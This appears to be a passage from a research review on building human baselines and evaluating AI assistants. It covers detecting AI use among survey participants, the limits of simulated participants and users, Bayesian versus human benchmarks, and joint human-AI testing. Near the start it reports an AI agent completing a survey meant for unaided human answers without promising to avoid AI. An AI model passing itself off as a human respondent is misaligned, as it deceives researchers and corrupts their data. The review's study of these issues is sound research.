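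Odd questions can also help identify participants who use AI. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people said "round" or "circle". When the survey asked for unaided answers, Gemini's and Claude's agents always refused to complete it. Perplexity's agent completed it in 7 of 30 attempts but never promised to avoid AI.

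None of these measures is secure, because a participant can read a chatbot's suggestion on a phone and click the same answer without leaving any trace of copying. The researchers surveyed in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) also worry that a warning may give participants the idea of using AI. A video check may be harder to fake, at least for AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed such a check, compared with 17% of AI agents.

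When a baseline will support an important claim, the safest way to check whether AI use affected it is to test some participants in person, under supervision. If they score about the same as the online group, AI use probably didn't affect the result much. Researchers should not exclude online participants just because their answers are close to the Bayesian ones, since that would also remove the best human reasoners.

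### Simulated people

The evidence suggests that language models don't have the same strengths and errors as people, so using them in place of human participants would save recruitment costs but probably wouldn't produce a valid human baseline.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a statement, for example about universal basic income, then read three Reddit comments and rated their agreement again. The models received a description of one person, including that person's first rating, and had to predict the second.

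The average prediction was close for five of the six models, but this hid errors in both directions. On a five-point scale, predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. Most models predicted too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. All the models changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

That last error would matter a lot in a study of belief updating. When people judged an AI system's accuracy, most of their reports didn't change after feedback. A simulated group could match the average change in people's reports without reproducing how often those reports stayed the same.

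The models also couldn't tell which comments people would find convincing, and the correlation between their rankings and people's was about zero. When they also had to guess the first rating from the person's age, education, personality and so on, all six got the final ratings systematically wrong. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, had similar results with 12 open models and 341 people. The models' guesses about people's initial beliefs correlated with the real ones at 0.31 at best, and 11 of the 12 models moved towards other people's opinions more than the participants did.

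Simulated users are more defensible because the same simulated user can talk to both the people and the models being tested as assistants. But they can make an assistant look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The AI agent serving them succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

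The simulated customers were too easy to help. They volunteered details that real people leave out until asked, and they rarely complained. Almost a third of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In a small test, instructions to behave more like real customers made some habits more realistic but made the simulated customers less realistic overall.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user also shifted the agents' success rate by up to nine points, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct the error.

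Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. This split seems reasonable. The flight experiment's rule-following travellers are good for measuring inference, but a high score with them doesn't show that an assistant can help real travellers.

### Should an assistant match Bayes' rule, match people or work well with them?

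Even a perfect human baseline doesn't determine what score an assistant should aim for. Where the probabilities are known, there is a strong case for following Bayes' rule, because copying people's errors would harm the user. An assistant that matched the practitioners' estimates after a positive mammogram would alarm a woman who probably doesn't have cancer. The human score still helps show how hard the problem is, but an assistant has no reason to aim only for that score.

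This argument is weaker when nobody can state the right probabilities, as with most questions about what a user wants. The Bayesian Assistant's results with real travellers showed that a benchmark built on false assumptions about users can be worse than a good guess.

Other researchers want models that match people, errors included. *Centaur* (2024) describes a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicted human behaviour better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment tested. Such a model could help researchers try out a study before recruiting anyone, or help a designer anticipate how users will misread a display, but it would be less useful for either purpose if it reasoned better than people do.

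The success of one such model doesn't extend to every task, and Centaur models did little better than chance in the button game. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's answers doesn't show that a model reaches them in the same way. That matters for explaining human thinking, or for predicting behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data.

An assistant often needs both to estimate probabilities correctly and to predict how people will judge them. If a patient has a positive mammogram, the assistant should use Bayes' rule to estimate the chance of cancer. It should also predict that the patient will take "positive" to mean that cancer is nearly certain, and might explain that most women with this result turn out not to have cancer. Researchers should therefore test the assistant's own estimates against the Bayesian benchmark and its predictions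 of the user's beliefs against real people's answers.

A third group of researchers objects to testing AI alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations" (unrelated to the Centaur model), in which people and AI solve a task together. They argue that developers improve whatever tests measure, so tests of AI alone encourage systems that replace people. Joint tests also measure qualities such as helpfulness directly. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar case and expect the change to be far better for society.

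The strongest reason to test an assistant together with its users is that its advice has no effect until a user acts on it. Suppose an assistant recommends the right flight 70% of the time. A careful user accepts 90% of the good recommendations and rejects 80% of the bad ones, then finds the right flight in three-quarters of the cases where they rejected a bad one. This user ends up with the right flight 81% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.75). A user who accepts only 75% of the good recommendations and rejects only 40% of the bad ones ends up with it 61.5% of the time, which is worse than following the assistant every time. A clearer explanation from the assistant might help the second user judge recommendations as well as the first, but testing the assistant alone would not measure that improvement.

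People working with AI don't always do better than AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) draws on a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which teams of people and AI did well at creating things but poorly at making judgements, and belief updating is a kind of judgement. In the clinical trial described earlier, even the clinicians who consulted the AI first scored slightly below the AI alone. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding test that compares people, AI, and people working with AI, found that the most successful participants worked out their approach with the AI instead of just having it carry out instructions.

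Joint tests require human studies, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says these are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, and that machine-learning teams lack experience in running them. It also proposes recording how much computing and how many minutes of human time each result took. That would help a company decide whether a 2-point gain is worth an extra ten minutes of a doctor's time.

A company deciding whether to give an assistant to its staff should run a joint test of people working with the AI, and compare the results with people alone and AI alone. Without the AI-alone group, it couldn't tell whether its staff were improving the assistant's advice or making it worse. Finding out what a system could do without supervision, or tracing a bad recommendation to a faulty update, requires the AI-alone score rather than a joint test. That score should be compared with the Bayesian benchmark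 and a well-matched human score.
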